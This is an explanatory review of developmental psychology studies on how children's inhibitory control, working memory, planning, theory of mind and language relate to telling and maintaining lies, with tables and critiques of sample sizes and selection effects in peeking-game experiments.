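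At one and a half and two, the children had to wait for a crisp. At two and a half, they pressed a red button when they saw a dog or a cat on a screen and tried not to press it when they saw a frog. How long they had waited at one and a half didn't predict what they did in the peeking game, but the later tests did. The number of children with a score is in brackets:

| What the child did at two and a half | Wait for the crisp at two (up to 90 seconds) | Correct responses to the frog (out of 5) |
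|---|---|---|
| Peeked and denied it | 44 seconds (19) | 2.4 (11) |
| Peeked and admitted it | 48 seconds (22) | 2.5 (13) |
| Didn't peek but said they had | 65 seconds (47) | 3.4 (25) |
| Didn't peek and said so | 82 seconds (40) | 3.6 (28) |

The children who neither peeked nor claimed to have peeked had the best inhibition. Children who had failed to wait the full 90 seconds at two had more than six times the odds of peeking later, whether they then lied (6.5 times) or confessed (6.4 times). The researchers conclude that at this age the game mainly measures whether a child can resist temptation and provides little evidence of whether she can lie.

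The lack of a difference between liars and confessors is less convincing because only 11 liars and 13 confessors, out of 252 children, had scores on the button task. With groups that small, the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of more than one standard deviation, and the gap Williams found in whispering was somewhat smaller. Half of the toddlers they counted as liars had also said nothing when asked whether they had peeked. If some of these toddlers were only shy, including them would have made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

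The more general problem is that researchers can compare liars with confessors only among children who peeked, and those children aren't a random sample. This can produce a link between inhibition and lying where there is none. Suppose that 50 out of 100 children have strong inhibition and that 50 care about obeying adults, with no connection between the two. If a child resists peeking only when she has both traits, 25 children don't peek and 75 do. Suppose also that peekers who care about obeying always confess and the others always lie, whatever their inhibition. Then all 25 peekers with strong inhibition lie, compared with 25 of the 50 with weak inhibition.

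Among the 75 peekers, 25 have strong inhibition. None of these 25 care about obeying, or they wouldn't have peeked, so they all lie. The other 50 have weak inhibition, and only half of them lie. A researcher who studied only the peekers would find that those with strong inhibition lie twice as often as those with weak inhibition, although in this example inhibition has no effect on lying.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If most children with strong inhibition never peek, those who do peek will have fairly similar, low inhibition scores, which makes a correlation between inhibition and lying hard to detect. This may have happened in the Polish study, where 65% of the children resisted peeking.

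This matters more when more children drop out of the comparison. In Williams's study, only seven of the 65 children didn't peek. Even if all seven had scored a perfect 30 for whispering and would have confessed had they peeked, the confessors' average would have risen only from 19.3 to about 21, still well below the liars' 26.6. In Evans and Lee's study, 13 of the 65 didn't peek, so selection could have had a larger effect, but probably not one large enough to create the whole association. The problem is therefore more serious for the Polish study, which found no link, than for the studies that found one.

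It's not clear why so few Polish toddlers peeked. They had to lift a box or bend down to look through a slot, which takes more effort than turning round. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues also suggest that Polish children may be more inclined to follow social rules than the North American children in earlier studies. A parent's presence doesn't seem to explain it, since children without a parent in the room peeked about as often.

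Among older children, inhibition may have less effect on who peeks. Allen and Lewis (2019), in *Who peeks*, note that inhibitory control predicted whether the children in Talwar and Lee's study lied or confessed, but not how soon they peeked. Allen and Lewis's own study, of 182 children aged about four and a half from poor families in Philadelphia and Trenton, suggests that other traits affect who peeks, because children with higher IQs and a better understanding of emotions held out for longer. Only 4.3% of the sample peeked and admitted it, so the researchers couldn't compare liars with confessors. By that age, at least in this group, nearly every child who peeked lied about it, so there was very little variation for inhibition to explain.

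The simplest way to avoid the selection problem is to use a game in which every child has a chance to lie. The arrow experiment did this, since nobody had to break a rule first. So did *Young children's self-benefiting lies and their relation to executive functioning*, in which children aged two to four could win a prize only by lying to an opponent. Most didn't lie, even after losing repeatedly, though more did as the game went on. Those who lied more often scored higher on theory of mind and on a combination of inhibitory control and flexible switching. In another game without peeking, Zhao and colleagues found that inhibitory control predicted later lying in 97 Chinese children. These results suggest that the association isn't due only to who peeks. But they concern lies told to win something, and a child who has several rounds to work out that honesty loses her the prize has more time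 to think than one who has to answer "Did you peek?" on the spot.

### Waiting and answering

Children who fail to resist peeking may still be able to lie about it, because "inhibitory control" covers more than one skill. Resisting the toy requires doing nothing for half a minute or more, while denying having looked requires holding back one answer and giving another, which takes a second. Carlson, Moses and Breton (2002) compared tests of the two skills. Children's scores on conflict tasks, in which they had to suppress one response and produce a different one, predicted how well they understood false beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for age, intelligence and working memory. Scores on a simple waiting task did not predict this understanding, and unlike the conflict scores, they were not related to working memory.

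A child could therefore be poor at waiting but fairly good at replacing one answer with another. Evans and Lee's results fit this, since the fruit task predicted lying and waiting for the gift didn't. It might also explain why the Polish researchers' crisp task predicted peeking so much better than lying. They chose their button task as a test of conflict, but it is a less clear case, because when the frog appears the child only has to keep her hand still. She doesn't have to produce a different response, as she does when she says "no" instead of "yes".

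Another possibility is that inhibition helps toddlers say "no" whether or not it's true. Among the Polish children who hadn't peeked, those who later said they had peeked waited less time for the crisp at age two than those who correctly said "no". If children with weak inhibition find it hard not to say "yes", some of those who peek will say "yes" for the same reason, and children with better inhibition will look like liars because they can say "no". This would explain why inhibition was associated with false denials in Evans and Lee's study, even if the children didn't mean to deceive anyone. Evans and Lee recognised the possibility but had too few children who hadn't peeked to test it.

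The Polish data don't fully support this explanation either. If it were right, toddlers who peeked and said "no" should also have had better inhibition than those who peeked and said "yes". They didn't, though the groups were small. Wishful denials might have cancelled out the effect. Some children with poor inhibition would say "yes" out of habit, and others would say "no" because they wished they hadn't looked.

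Białecka-Pikul and colleagues propose timing children's answers to "Did you peek?" They expect liars to answer fastest, and honest children who didn't peek to answer slowest, if early denials are impulsive. If the denials are instead deliberate lies of the kind Walczyk and colleagues describe, toddlers who lie should take longer to answer than those who confess.

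## Working memory, planning and keeping a story consistent

Between the ages of three and seven, children get much better at covering up a false denial. When Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee asked follow-up questions in a 2002 version of the peeking game, 16% of three-year-olds and 60% of seven-year-olds avoided giving themselves away, according to Williams. If the activation–decision–construction model is right, the children who manage this should have better working memory, planning skills and understanding of second-order beliefs than other liars.

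### Five questions after a denial

Alloway, McCallum and colleagues (2015), in *Liar, Liar, Working Memory on Fire*, played the peeking game with quiz cards instead of toys. Each card had a multiple-choice question on the front and the answer on the back, printed in coloured ink above an unrelated picture. The first two questions were easy, and the experimenter showed the child the back of each card afterwards. One answer was in red ink with a picture of a car, and the other was in blue ink with a boat.

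A child won a prize for three right answers. The third question was the name of the boy in "Spaceboy", a cartoon that doesn't exist, and the choices were Jim, Ben, Lee and Tom. The experimenter told the child not to look at the back, which had the answer, "Jim", in green ink and a picture of a monkey. The experimenter then left the room for a minute.

Suppose a girl looks at the back of the card and then says she didn't. The table goes through five more questions she is asked. Alloway and colleagues asked the ones about the name, the ink and the picture. The other two are invented, but a suspicious adult might well ask them.

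| Question | What she has to keep in mind | What a child who hadn't looked might say | What would give her away |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the boy's name?" | The answer is Jim, and she has denied looking | Any of the four names | Nothing yet, since one guess in four would be "Jim" |
| "How did you know it was Jim?" | She has denied looking and has just said "Jim" | "I guessed" | "It says so on the back" |
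| "What colour is the ink?" | The ink is green, and she shouldn't know that | "Red", "blue" or "I don't know" | "Green", though it could be a lucky guess |
| "What picture is on the back?" | It's a monkey, and the other cards had a car and a boat | "A plane" or "I don't know" | "A monkey" |
| "What happens in *Spaceboy*?" | How she explained knowing the name | "I don't know, I've never seen it" | An answer that doesn't fit her explanation |

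The question about the picture is the most likely to give the girl away. After a car and a boat, an honest child might guess another vehicle, but hardly anyone would guess a monkey. She has to stop herself from saying "monkey" and think of an answer that a child who had seen only the first two cards would give.

The last question is easy if she said earlier that she had guessed the name, but if she said she had seen the cartoon, she has to invent a plot. "I don't know" would have got her past the questions about the ink and the picture, but here it contradicts her claim to have seen the cartoon. That contradiction ruins the lie, even though it isn't strictly leakage, because she doesn't reveal anything she claims not to know.

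Trum describes some older children who feign ignorance and others who make up further lies to explain how they know something. A child who feigns ignorance has to remember only that she isn't supposed to have looked, while one who invents explanations has more to remember with every answer. Working memory should therefore matter most when children invent things and the questions continue for some time. It may matter much less in the usual peeking game, where there are only one or two follow-up questions and "I don't know" counts as a success.

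Planning could help her before she says anything about the card. If she foresees that the right answer, "Jim", will invite awkward questions, she can say "Ben" instead. She gives up the prize by doing this, somewhat as the first move in the Tower of Hanoi takes the small disc away from where it has to end up. Of the 27 children who looked at the card and denied it, 26 said "Jim".

Alloway and colleagues left the other child out of their analysis because the questions about the ink and the picture were only for children who gave the right name. In the toy version of the game, a child who peeks and then names the wrong toy counts as maintaining the lie. By that standard, the child they left out may have been the best liar in the sample, unless she misread the card.

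### Denying and covering up

To find out what maintaining a lie requires, researchers have to compare liars who give themselves away with liars who don't, rather than comparing liars with children who confess. Talwar and Lee (2008) made both comparisons with children aged three to eight. By Williams's account, children who falsely denied peeking did better than those who confessed on a version of the Stroop task and on first-order false-belief questions. Among the liars, those who then avoided giving themselves away did better on second-order questions.

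Talwar and Lee also gave the children a memory game, which Alloway and colleagues describe. Six boxes contained stickers, and the child opened one at a time and took out the sticker. The experimenter rearranged the boxes after each turn, so the child had to remember which ones were already empty. Liars, confessors and children who hadn't peeked did about equally well.

This null result doesn't show that working memory is unimportant for maintaining a lie, because the comparison put all the liars in one group, whether or not they later gave themselves away. Alloway and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the box game tests visuospatial memory (memory for what things look like and where they are), while a liar under questioning has to keep track of words. Williams cites the same study as evidence that working memory helps children lie, because the Stroop task requires some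 working memory as well as inhibition. Whether Talwar and Lee's results count for or against working memory therefore depends on which of their tests one takes to measure it.

Evans and Lee (2011), in *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, left 8- to 16-year-olds each alone with the answers to a test and asked them not to look, but most did. The researchers then asked a series of questions to find out who would lie about looking and how sophisticated the lies were. Executive function was related to how sophisticated the lies were, but not to whether participants lied. Alloway and colleagues report that participants with a longer backward digit span were better at controlling leakage, which means keeping later answers consistent with the lie. Williams reports the same for those who did better on the Tower of London, a planning puzzle.

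These results fit the idea that denying is easy but covering up the lie is hard. However, Williams points out that by age eight most children who peek lie about it, which, as in Allen and Lewis's sample, would leave little variation in lying for any ability to explain. The null result therefore doesn't conflict with the evidence that toddlers with better inhibition are more likely to deny peeking. Perhaps inhibition limits who can lie at two or three, but by eight nearly every child has enough to say "no", and whether they do depends more on what they want.

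### Verbal memory in six- and seven-year-olds

Alloway and colleagues designed the quiz-card study to test whether verbal working memory is the kind that matters for lying. They chose six- and seven-year-olds because earlier research suggested that children can lie successfully and avoid leakage by that age.

In the verbal test, children saw a red letter for one second, then a black one, and had to say whether the two were the same. After several pairs, they had to recall all the red letters in order. The visuospatial test worked the same way with coloured shapes in a four-by-four grid, and children had to recall where each shape had been. Both tests require children to remember things while doing something else, which is closer to answering questions during a lie than repeating a list of digits is.

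Only 28 of the 114 children who weren't allowed to look at the card did so, and one of them confessed. Without that child and the one who got the name wrong, 26 remained. The researchers called 12 of these good liars, because they gave wrong answers about both the ink and the picture. The other 14, who got at least one of the two right, were bad liars. Another 21 children had permission to look, and the researchers divided 14 of those who did so in the same way. These are the average scores:

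| Group | Number | Verbal memory | Visuospatial memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed to look, both answers wrong | 12 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| Not allowed to look, at least one right | 14 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Allowed to look, both answers wrong | 4 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| Allowed to look, at least one right | 10 | 44.4 | 53.3 |

Alloway and colleagues conclude that good liars have better verbal working memory, but not better visuospatial memory. Their statistical tests support this only weakly. When they analysed both kinds of memory together across all 40 children, good and bad liars didn't differ significantly (p = 0.27). A difference at least this large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if memory had nothing to do with lying.

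The claim about verbal memory rests on an interaction, meaning that the gap between good and bad liars was larger among children who weren't allowed to look than among those who were. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053, slightly above that threshold.

The interaction also depends heavily on the four children in the third row, and it isn't clear that they were lying. Nine of the 17 children who looked with permission admitted it, so at least six of the 14 in the table must have admitted it. Some of those who got the ink and the picture wrong may have forgotten them.

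Comparing the top two rows directly gives a clearer result. They differ by 6.7 points, or about one standard deviation, and a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.02. But with only 26 children, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points. The observed gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46, whereas Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues cite a pooled estimate of 0.13 for children's lying and executive function. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so if the link with verbal memory is real, it's probably much weaker than it appears here.

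Counting wrong answers as skilful lies is also a problem because a child who turned the card over just long enough to read "Jim" might not have noticed the ink, and could then get its colour wrong without trying to hide anything. But this can't easily explain the result. Children with poor memories should be more likely to forget what was on the card and so be counted as good liars, which would hide or even reverse a link between good memory and good lying.

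The researchers also didn't test whether verbal memory mattered more than visuospatial memory. They found a significant result for only one of the two, but with so few children, that could easily happen even if both mattered equally.

Selection is less of a concern in this study than in the research on inhibition. Children who peeked had almost the same verbal memory scores as those who didn't (48.9 and 49.4), so there's little sign that the temptation singled out children with unusually good or bad memories. The low rate of peeking mainly made the sample small. Alloway and colleagues suspect that the British children took "peeking" to be a moral offence or thought the experimenter was trying to trick them. Nearly half of the children who looked with permission denied having looked, whereas none did in a similar earlier study.

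### Inventing reasons to like a sock

Politeness often requires a child to say more than "no". In another study in her thesis, Williams gave the disappointing-gift task to 79 children aged 6 to 12. The possible presents ranged from a colourful slinky to a knitted sock. An adult asked each child how they liked the gift, then what they liked about it and what they planned to do with it. Every child later told a different adult that they would rather swap it.

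Forty-seven children (59%) said they liked the gift, and 25 of them gave plausible answers to the follow-up questions, such as that the socks were soft and would be good to wear on a cold day. Williams counted "I don't know" and "I would give them to my brother" as failures. The second is debatable, since people do give away things they think are nice.

Under the model, working memory should matter more for maintaining the lie than for telling it. Williams found the opposite. Children who told the polite lie did better than honest children on the digit-span test (15.6 compared with 13.4) and the Stroop test (52.3 compared with 45.7). Neither score predicted which liars would maintain the lie, but age and second-order belief understanding did.

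One reason may be that the first polite lie is harder than a denial, because the child has to hide her disappointment and look pleased while she says that she likes the sock. The follow-up questions may not strain her memory much, because her only earlier claim is that she likes the gift, and an answer like "it's soft" can hardly contradict that. To answer them she needs imagination and some idea of what a grateful person would say, and digit span doesn't measure either of these.

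The difference between the two results may also be due to chance. Liars who maintained the lie scored slightly higher than those who didn't, by about a third of a standard deviation on both tests. With groups of 25 and 22, the study could reliably have detected only a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The link between digit span and telling the lie was borderline. Each extra point raised the odds of lying by an estimated 20%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from no increase to 43%. Some of the children who admitted that they didn't like the sock may have been able to lie, but hoped that honesty would get them something better.

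### Planning

O'Connor, Dykstra and Evans (2020) studied how three- and four-year-olds maintain lies, which most children that age still fail to do. In the experiment, which Hamzagic describes in *The emerging ability to maintain lies in pre-school aged children*, 93 children played the peeking game, where the last toy was an elephant that made no sound. Fifty peeked and denied it, and 18 of those (36%) managed not to name the elephant when the experimenter asked them to guess.

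The successful liars did better on a simplified Tower of London, in which the child moved rings between three pegs to copy a pattern. They also did better on the day–night task, but not on another test of inhibition, in which a child has to obey a bear puppet and ignore a dragon. This may be because a child can ignore the dragon just by keeping still, whereas in the day–night task she has to replace one answer with another. She has to do the same to lie that the toy is a dog when she knows it is an elephant.

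Working memory, measured by backward digit span, wasn't related to maintenance. This is only weak evidence against the model. Reversing a list of digits may be too hard for many three-year-olds, so the test may not distinguish well between them. The day–night task, on which the successful liars did better, also draws on working memory.

The results for planning are more consistent than those for working memory. Planning was associated with maintenance in the preschoolers, with better leakage control in Evans and Lee's 8- to 16-year-olds, and even with the initial denial in Williams's study of toddlers. But at least one study of three- to five-year-olds, which Williams mentions, found no relation between lying and planning, as measured by a task that involved making a sequence of movements.

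The role of planning in lying is less clear. In the peeking game, the experimenter asks about the toy seconds after the denial, which leaves little time to work out a strategy. A child could prepare an answer while waiting for the experimenter to return, but none of these studies recorded whether children did.

The tower puzzles may measure more than planning. Hamzagic notes that O'Connor, Dykstra and Evans scored the time and number of moves children took, and neither measures planning directly. A child can solve an easy puzzle by trial and error, and a child who can plan will still do badly if she grabs the nearest ring. Doing well also requires remembering the rules and resisting the obvious move, so the link with lying might come from working memory or inhibition rather than planning.

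*Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reports that a "planning" score predicted how well primary-school children controlled leakage. The score came from a theory-of-mind test and measured how well children understood the part that planning plays when people form an interpretation. The researchers suggest that this understanding helped children adjust their explanations to what the listener might think. The result therefore shows little about whether skill at tower puzzles helps.

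### Children under cross-examination

A study of whether working memory helps people lie should ask them a lot of questions. Saykaly (2015) did this in *Assessing the Veracity of Children's Reports* with 88 children aged 9 to 12. A researcher visited each child at home, tested their executive function and theory of mind, and played a card game with them. She also played Operation with half of them, which involves removing pieces from a cartoon patient. She then told half of all the children that she had made a mistake and asked them to lie for her, without giving them a script. Those who had played Operation had to deny it, and the others had to say they had played.

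About a week later, each child testified in a mock courtroom, in front of a judge and two lawyers in robes. The first lawyer asked open questions about the visit and then direct questions about the game. The second lawyer's cross-examination was meant to be mentally demanding. The child had to describe the visit in reverse order, answer unexpected questions such as who had sat closest to the door, and then tell the whole story again from the beginning.

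Overall, 69% of the children kept to their story throughout, and those telling the truth found this easier. Both honest and lying children had trouble recalling events in order, forwards or backwards.

Eighty-eight university students then each watched videos of four children and judged whether they were telling the truth. They were right 49% of the time after the first lawyer's questions and 52% after the cross-examination, so they did no better than someone tossing a coin. The averages for honest and lying children show how little the harder questions helped:

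| Children | Judged correctly after direct questions | Judged correctly after cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 71% | 63% |
| Lying | 28% | 42% |

The students were more suspicious of both honest children and liars after the cross-examination, and this general rise in suspicion explains most of the apparent improvement in catching liars. After the direct questions, they thought that about 30% of the honest children and 28% of the liars were lying. After the cross-examination, the figures were about 38% and 42%.

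Saykaly then tested which abilities predicted how often the students judged a child correctly, after adjusting for age and for whether the child was lying. After the direct questions, only inhibitory control predicted this, and children with more of it were harder to judge. After the cross-examination, children with better planning skills or theory of mind were harder to judge, but children with better working memory were easier. The students judged a child correctly about 13 percentage points less often if the child scored three points higher in planning, which is one standard deviation on the usual scale for these tests. They judged a child correctly about 6 percentage points more often if the child scored one standard deviation higher in working memory.

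Saykaly had predicted that better working memory would make children harder to judge. She suggests that children with good working memory may have checked their answers more carefully and taken longer to reply, which could have influenced the students. That might explain why the students caught more of the liars with good working memory. But if slow answers look suspicious, the students should also have mistaken honest children with good working memory for liars.

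A simpler explanation is that honest children with good memories gave better evidence. A child who played only a card game can describe the visit backwards more accurately if she has a good working memory, and the students may have rightly believed her. Saykaly analysed honest and lying children together, so her results can't separate this from an effect on lying. The finding about planning has the same problem. Children with better planning skills may have been more convincing liars, or honest children whose answers sounded rehearsed.

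The scores were also imprecise, because only four students judged each child. Saykaly used stepwise regression, which keeps only the predictors that reach significance and so tends to pick up some by chance. None of the abilities predicted how credible or believable the students found the children, which is strange if planning helps a child tell a convincing lie. Comparing only the lying children would be a fairer test of whether working memory helps them under cross-examination, though it would include only about 44 of the 88 children.

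## Theory of mind as partner or rival explanation

In two of the studies of lie maintenance, children who covered up their lies understood second-order beliefs better than children who gave themselves away. In one of them, Williams's study of unwanted presents, digit span made no clear difference. Perhaps many children give themselves away because they don't realise what their answers reveal, even if they have enough memory and self-control to hide it.

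### What a liar has to know about the listener

Yeter and colleagues told the 128 children in their study a story about a mother who finds a half-eaten apple in her bed. She asks her two sons, "Who put something in my bed?" Peter says, "I did not put anything in your bed." Tom says, "I did not put an apple in your bed." Tom gives himself away, because his mother never mentioned an apple.

To try the lie, Tom needs some first-order understanding that his mother didn't see him do it and so might believe that he didn't. To avoid the slip, he also needs the second-order understanding that she wouldn't expect an innocent boy to know what was in the bed. Of the children who heard the story, 73% spotted the mistake, picking Tom and giving the apple as the reason. Children who passed the first-order belief question did better, even after the researchers adjusted for age.

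Children begin to mislead others about a prize at roughly the age when they begin to pass first-order tests. In a 1992 experiment by Joan Peskin, 87% of five-year-olds but 29% of three-year-olds lied about where a prize was, as Prodan reports in *Individual and Contextual Factors Involved in School-Age Children's Self-Serving Dishonest Behavior* (2023). In a doctoral dissertation, Klafka found that three-year-olds' spontaneous lies were related to their understanding of false beliefs, and that four-year-olds adapted their lies to what the listener knew. But in *Children's Lie-Telling and Self-Awareness as an Honesty Promoting Technique*, Bender played the peeking game with 64 children and found that lying wasn't significantly related to first-order understanding, inhibitory control or visuospatial memory. Only the children who peeked could lie, so the comparison included fewer than 64 children.

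But a child may not need to understand false beliefs to say "no". It may be enough to realise that the adult didn't see her and so doesn't know. She may need even less in the hide-and-seek game, where the first thing to grasp is that the other player wants the sticker too. When Zhao and colleagues followed children over eight months, understanding that other people want different things was the clearest predictor of later lying. Inhibitory control and knowing that others can be ignorant of something were only marginally significant predictors, and false-belief understanding didn't predict lying.

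Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) used a quiz version of the peeking game to test whether second-order understanding helps schoolchildren maintain a lie under follow-up questions. According to Yeter and colleagues, the children who did better on second-order belief questions also kept their answers more consistent with their denials. This fits the activation–decision–construction model, but executive function improves over the same years, so the correlation can't show which ability the children were using.

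Theory of mind may also affect who peeks, which would create the same selection problem as with inhibition. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with a better theory of mind were less likely to cheat, perhaps because they realised that they might get caught. But among the paper's own 196 children, aged 9 to 11, those who better understood how people interpret things were more likely to cheat, to lie about it and to keep up the lie.

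### Two abilities that grow together

*Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between executive function and false-belief understanding. The association was similar across cultures and tests of executive function, but varied with the type of false-belief test.

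This overlap makes it hard to say which ability explains lying. Suppose that skill at lying correlates 0.25 with belief understanding and 0.20 with executive function, and that the two abilities correlate 0.40 with each other. (These numbers are invented.) To find out what executive function adds, a researcher can ask whether it still predicts lying among children who are equally good at belief questions. The adjusted correlation is

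(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.25²) × (1 − 0.40²)) ≈ 0.11.

So the link with executive function falls by almost half. The link with belief understanding, adjusted in the same way, falls from 0.25 to 0.19. A researcher would need about 600 children to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11, but most studies of the peeking game include only a few dozen liars. One small study may therefore find that only theory of mind matters, and another that only executive function does, even if both matter a little in every sample.

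A larger sample wouldn't fully solve the problem. If self-control at three helps a child learn about beliefs by four, and this understanding lets her lie well at five, then executive function contributes to her lying. Adjusting for belief understanding would remove this contribution from the results. Whether the adjustment makes sense depends on why the two abilities are correlated, and psychologists disagree about that.

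### Showing an understanding or acquiring it

There are three main explanations, and they have different implications for lying:

| Account | Why the two abilities go together | What it predicts about lying |
|---|---|---|
| Expression | Children already understand false beliefs, but need executive function to act on that understanding | An easier task should let young children deceive straight away |
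| Acquisition, or emergence | Children need executive function to learn that beliefs can be false | An easier task shouldn't help children who haven't learned this yet, and early executive function should predict later lying through belief understanding |
| Shared demands | Belief tests and executive function tests happen to require some of the same skills | A belief test that doesn't require those skills should predict lying less well |

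The arrow experiment by Carlson, Moses and Hix fits the expression account best, because three-year-olds did better when they no longer had to point. Supporters of this account think the concept of belief appears very early. Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006) describe a version in which children have the concept by their second year, when they start to pretend, but fail the standard tests until about four because their mental processing is limited.

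Some of the evidence for early understanding comes from infants. *False-belief understanding in infants* (Baillargeon, Scott and He, 2010) reviews experiments that don't ask any questions. In some of these, a toy moves while a character is away, and infants look longer if the character then goes straight to the toy's new place, as if this surprised them. But other laboratories have often failed to reproduce such findings, according to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025). Infants might also expect people to go where they last saw something, without any idea of what those people believe. The arrow experiment probably supports the expression account better than the research on infants does.

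The standard tests may also be too demanding because of the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when judging what someone else thinks. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues found in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* that younger children were as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief test that didn't require them to overcome this difficulty. This result fits both the expression account and the shared-demands account.

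The same difficulty comes up in telling and detecting lies. A girl who has peeked at a toy drum must ignore what she knows in order to guess as if she hadn't seen it. A child listening to the apple story already knows about the apple, so Tom's answer may sound normal until she remembers that nobody told him. If children who are good at ignoring what they know do well on all these tasks, belief scores will predict both telling and detecting lies, even if understanding beliefs contributes little. Yeter and colleagues didn't measure executive function, so they couldn't rule this out.

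Other research suggests that the standard tests are too easy. In a common version, Maxi leaves his chocolate in one box, somebody moves it to another while he is away, and the child is asked where he will look for it. A child can get the right answer by thinking, "Maxi didn't see, so he'll get it wrong," because there is only one wrong box. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021) describes research that added a third box. With two wrong boxes to choose from, four- and five-year-olds guessed between them. The researchers concluded that children don't reliably understand false beliefs until six or seven.

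If they are right, a four-year-old who denies peeking may only be thinking that the adult didn't see her and so doesn't know. That reasoning is enough for her to say "no", but not to predict how the adult will interpret her next answer. Their account would also mean that children come to understand false beliefs at about the age when they learn to keep their lies consistent. The timing suggests a link, but executive function and language are also improving at that age.

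Devine and Hughes found that early executive function predicts later belief understanding, but not the reverse. This is the best evidence for the acquisition account, but it doesn't rule out the expression account. Children with good executive function at three tend to still have it at four, when it would help them show what they know on the later test. Devine and Hughes favour a hybrid in which executive function helps children both to acquire the understanding and to express it. On that view, a three-year-old may fail to lie because they lack the understanding or because they can't express it, and changing the task would help only some children.

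### Language as a third factor

De Villiers and de Villiers think language is an important part of the explanation. They point to sentences such as "Miriam said that she baked the bread", which can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. Children take time to master this grammar. In one test, they hear that a woman said she had found her slipper, but that it was really a mouse. When asked what the woman said she had found, three-year-olds consistently answer "mouse", even though the question doesn't require them to work out what she was thinking.

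The researchers followed 258 children aged three to five, from under-resourced communities, for several months. At the first test, inhibitory control, vocabulary and understanding these sentences all contributed to false-belief scores. By the last test, understanding the sentences made the main direct contribution, while earlier vocabulary and inhibitory control contributed indirectly. In a separate experiment they cite, training Mandarin-speaking children on such sentences improved their understanding of false beliefs, so the relationship probably isn't just a side effect of general development.

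A child who lies has to keep "I said I didn't look" separate from "I looked". If she can't yet separate what someone said from what was true, she may have trouble keeping track of her own denial. Researchers studying lying could mistake this difficulty for poor working memory or a weak theory of mind if they adjust only for vocabulary.

### Lying by autistic children

Autistic children often find false-belief tests harder than other children do, so psychologists have studied these children to see whether someone can lie without much understanding of beliefs. In *Exploring the Ability to Deceive in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Li, Kelley and colleagues (2011) found that autistic children, like typically developing ones, lie to hide something they have done wrong.

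Another group of researchers had autistic children, children with intellectual disability and typically developing children play both the peeking game and the hide-and-seek game. The autistic children lied least in both games. Low general ability can't easily explain this, since the children with intellectual disability lied more. Among the autistic children, those with better working memory lied more, but theory-of-mind scores weren't related to lying. The researchers concluded that autistic children lie by a different route from typically developing children.

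The children may remember what has worked. A child can win at hide-and-seek by learning that the adult looks wherever she points, without considering what the adult believes. This explanation is less convincing for the peeking game, where she gets only one chance to deny having looked. The finding might also be a product of the tests. If most of the autistic children got low scores for theory of mind, the scores couldn't have predicted much.

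An earlier study, *Lie-telling behavior in children with autism and its relation to false-belief understanding*, seems to point the other way. In it, 77% of the children peeked, with no significant difference between autistic and typically developing children. Of the typically developing children, 96% then lied about it, compared with 72% of the autistic children, who were also worse at maintaining their lies. Liars had higher false-belief scores than children who told the truth.

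However, nearly all the children who confessed must have been autistic. If equal numbers had peeked in each group, the percentages would imply that seven out of eight confessors were autistic, compared with three out of seven liars. If the researchers pooled the two groups before comparing liars with confessors, the liars' higher scores might reflect only the difference between autistic and typically developing children. Both studies could then be right, because autistic children may lie less often as a group and have lower belief scores even if those scores do little to predict which autistic children lie. Differences in executive function could also contribute to the gap between the groups, so studying autistic children doesn't fully isolate theory of mind.

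### Telling the truth to deceive

You can mislead an opponent who expects a lie by telling the truth, as when a poker player openly says that she has a good hand. Psychologists call switching between truths and lies in this way second-order deception. Fu, Ding and colleagues studied it with a modified hide-and-seek game in *Children's second-order lying* (2018). According to Prodan, some children could do it at four, and success among four- to six-year-olds was related to understanding second-order ignorance, but not to second-order false belief or flexible switching.

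Second-order ignorance means one person doesn't know what another person knows. In the chocolate story, Marieke doesn't know that Kevin saw her move the chocolate. Recognising her ignorance is easier than predicting where Marieke thinks Kevin will look, because the child doesn't have to work out a specific false belief.

Prodan, Ding and Visu-Petra (2024) gave 101 children aged 8 to 10 a longer version of the game. The child hid a coin in one hand and said "left" or "right", and the opponent guessed where it was. In the first round, the opponent always chose the hand the child hadn't named, so the child had to tell the truth to keep the coin. In the second, he always chose the hand she named, so she had to lie. The third round required the truth again, and in the fourth his choices followed a fixed random order. One of the last two rounds required the truth and the other required lies, and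 the order varied between children. Each round had up to seven turns, and the child needed to win four.

About 71% of the children met the researchers' standard of four successful turns. Children did better if they understood second-order ignorance and had better verbal working memory, measured by backward digit span. The researchers also tested inhibition and switching, but Prodan doesn't list either among the predictors. At first sight, theory of mind and working memory seem to work together, since the child has to see that the opponent may be expecting a trick and remember how the opponent has been responding.

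But a child can do well without thinking about the opponent's mind, just by repeating whatever won the last turn and switching after a loss. In every round except the random one, she would lose at most one turn before reaching four wins, so she would win at least 80% of the time. To follow this rule, she has to remember what she said and whether it worked, which might explain the link with working memory. The rule doesn't explain why understanding second-order ignorance helped.

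The children did worse than they would have done by following the rule. They were right about 71% of the time when they had to tell the truth and 52% when they had to lie. (Prodan's summary describes both figures as lies, but gives the higher one for the more common response, which was the truth.) Older children did worse than younger ones, although the researchers had expected them to do better. Perhaps some of them tried to outguess an opponent who was only following a pattern, in which case the kind of reasoning the game was supposed to measure would have lowered their scores.

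Prodan attributes the better results with truthful answers to habit, since three rounds required the truth and only two required lies. That fits the idea that people find their most practised answer easiest. But children also tell the truth more often outside the game, and the first round required it, either of which could also explain the difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run a version in which lies came first and were more common.

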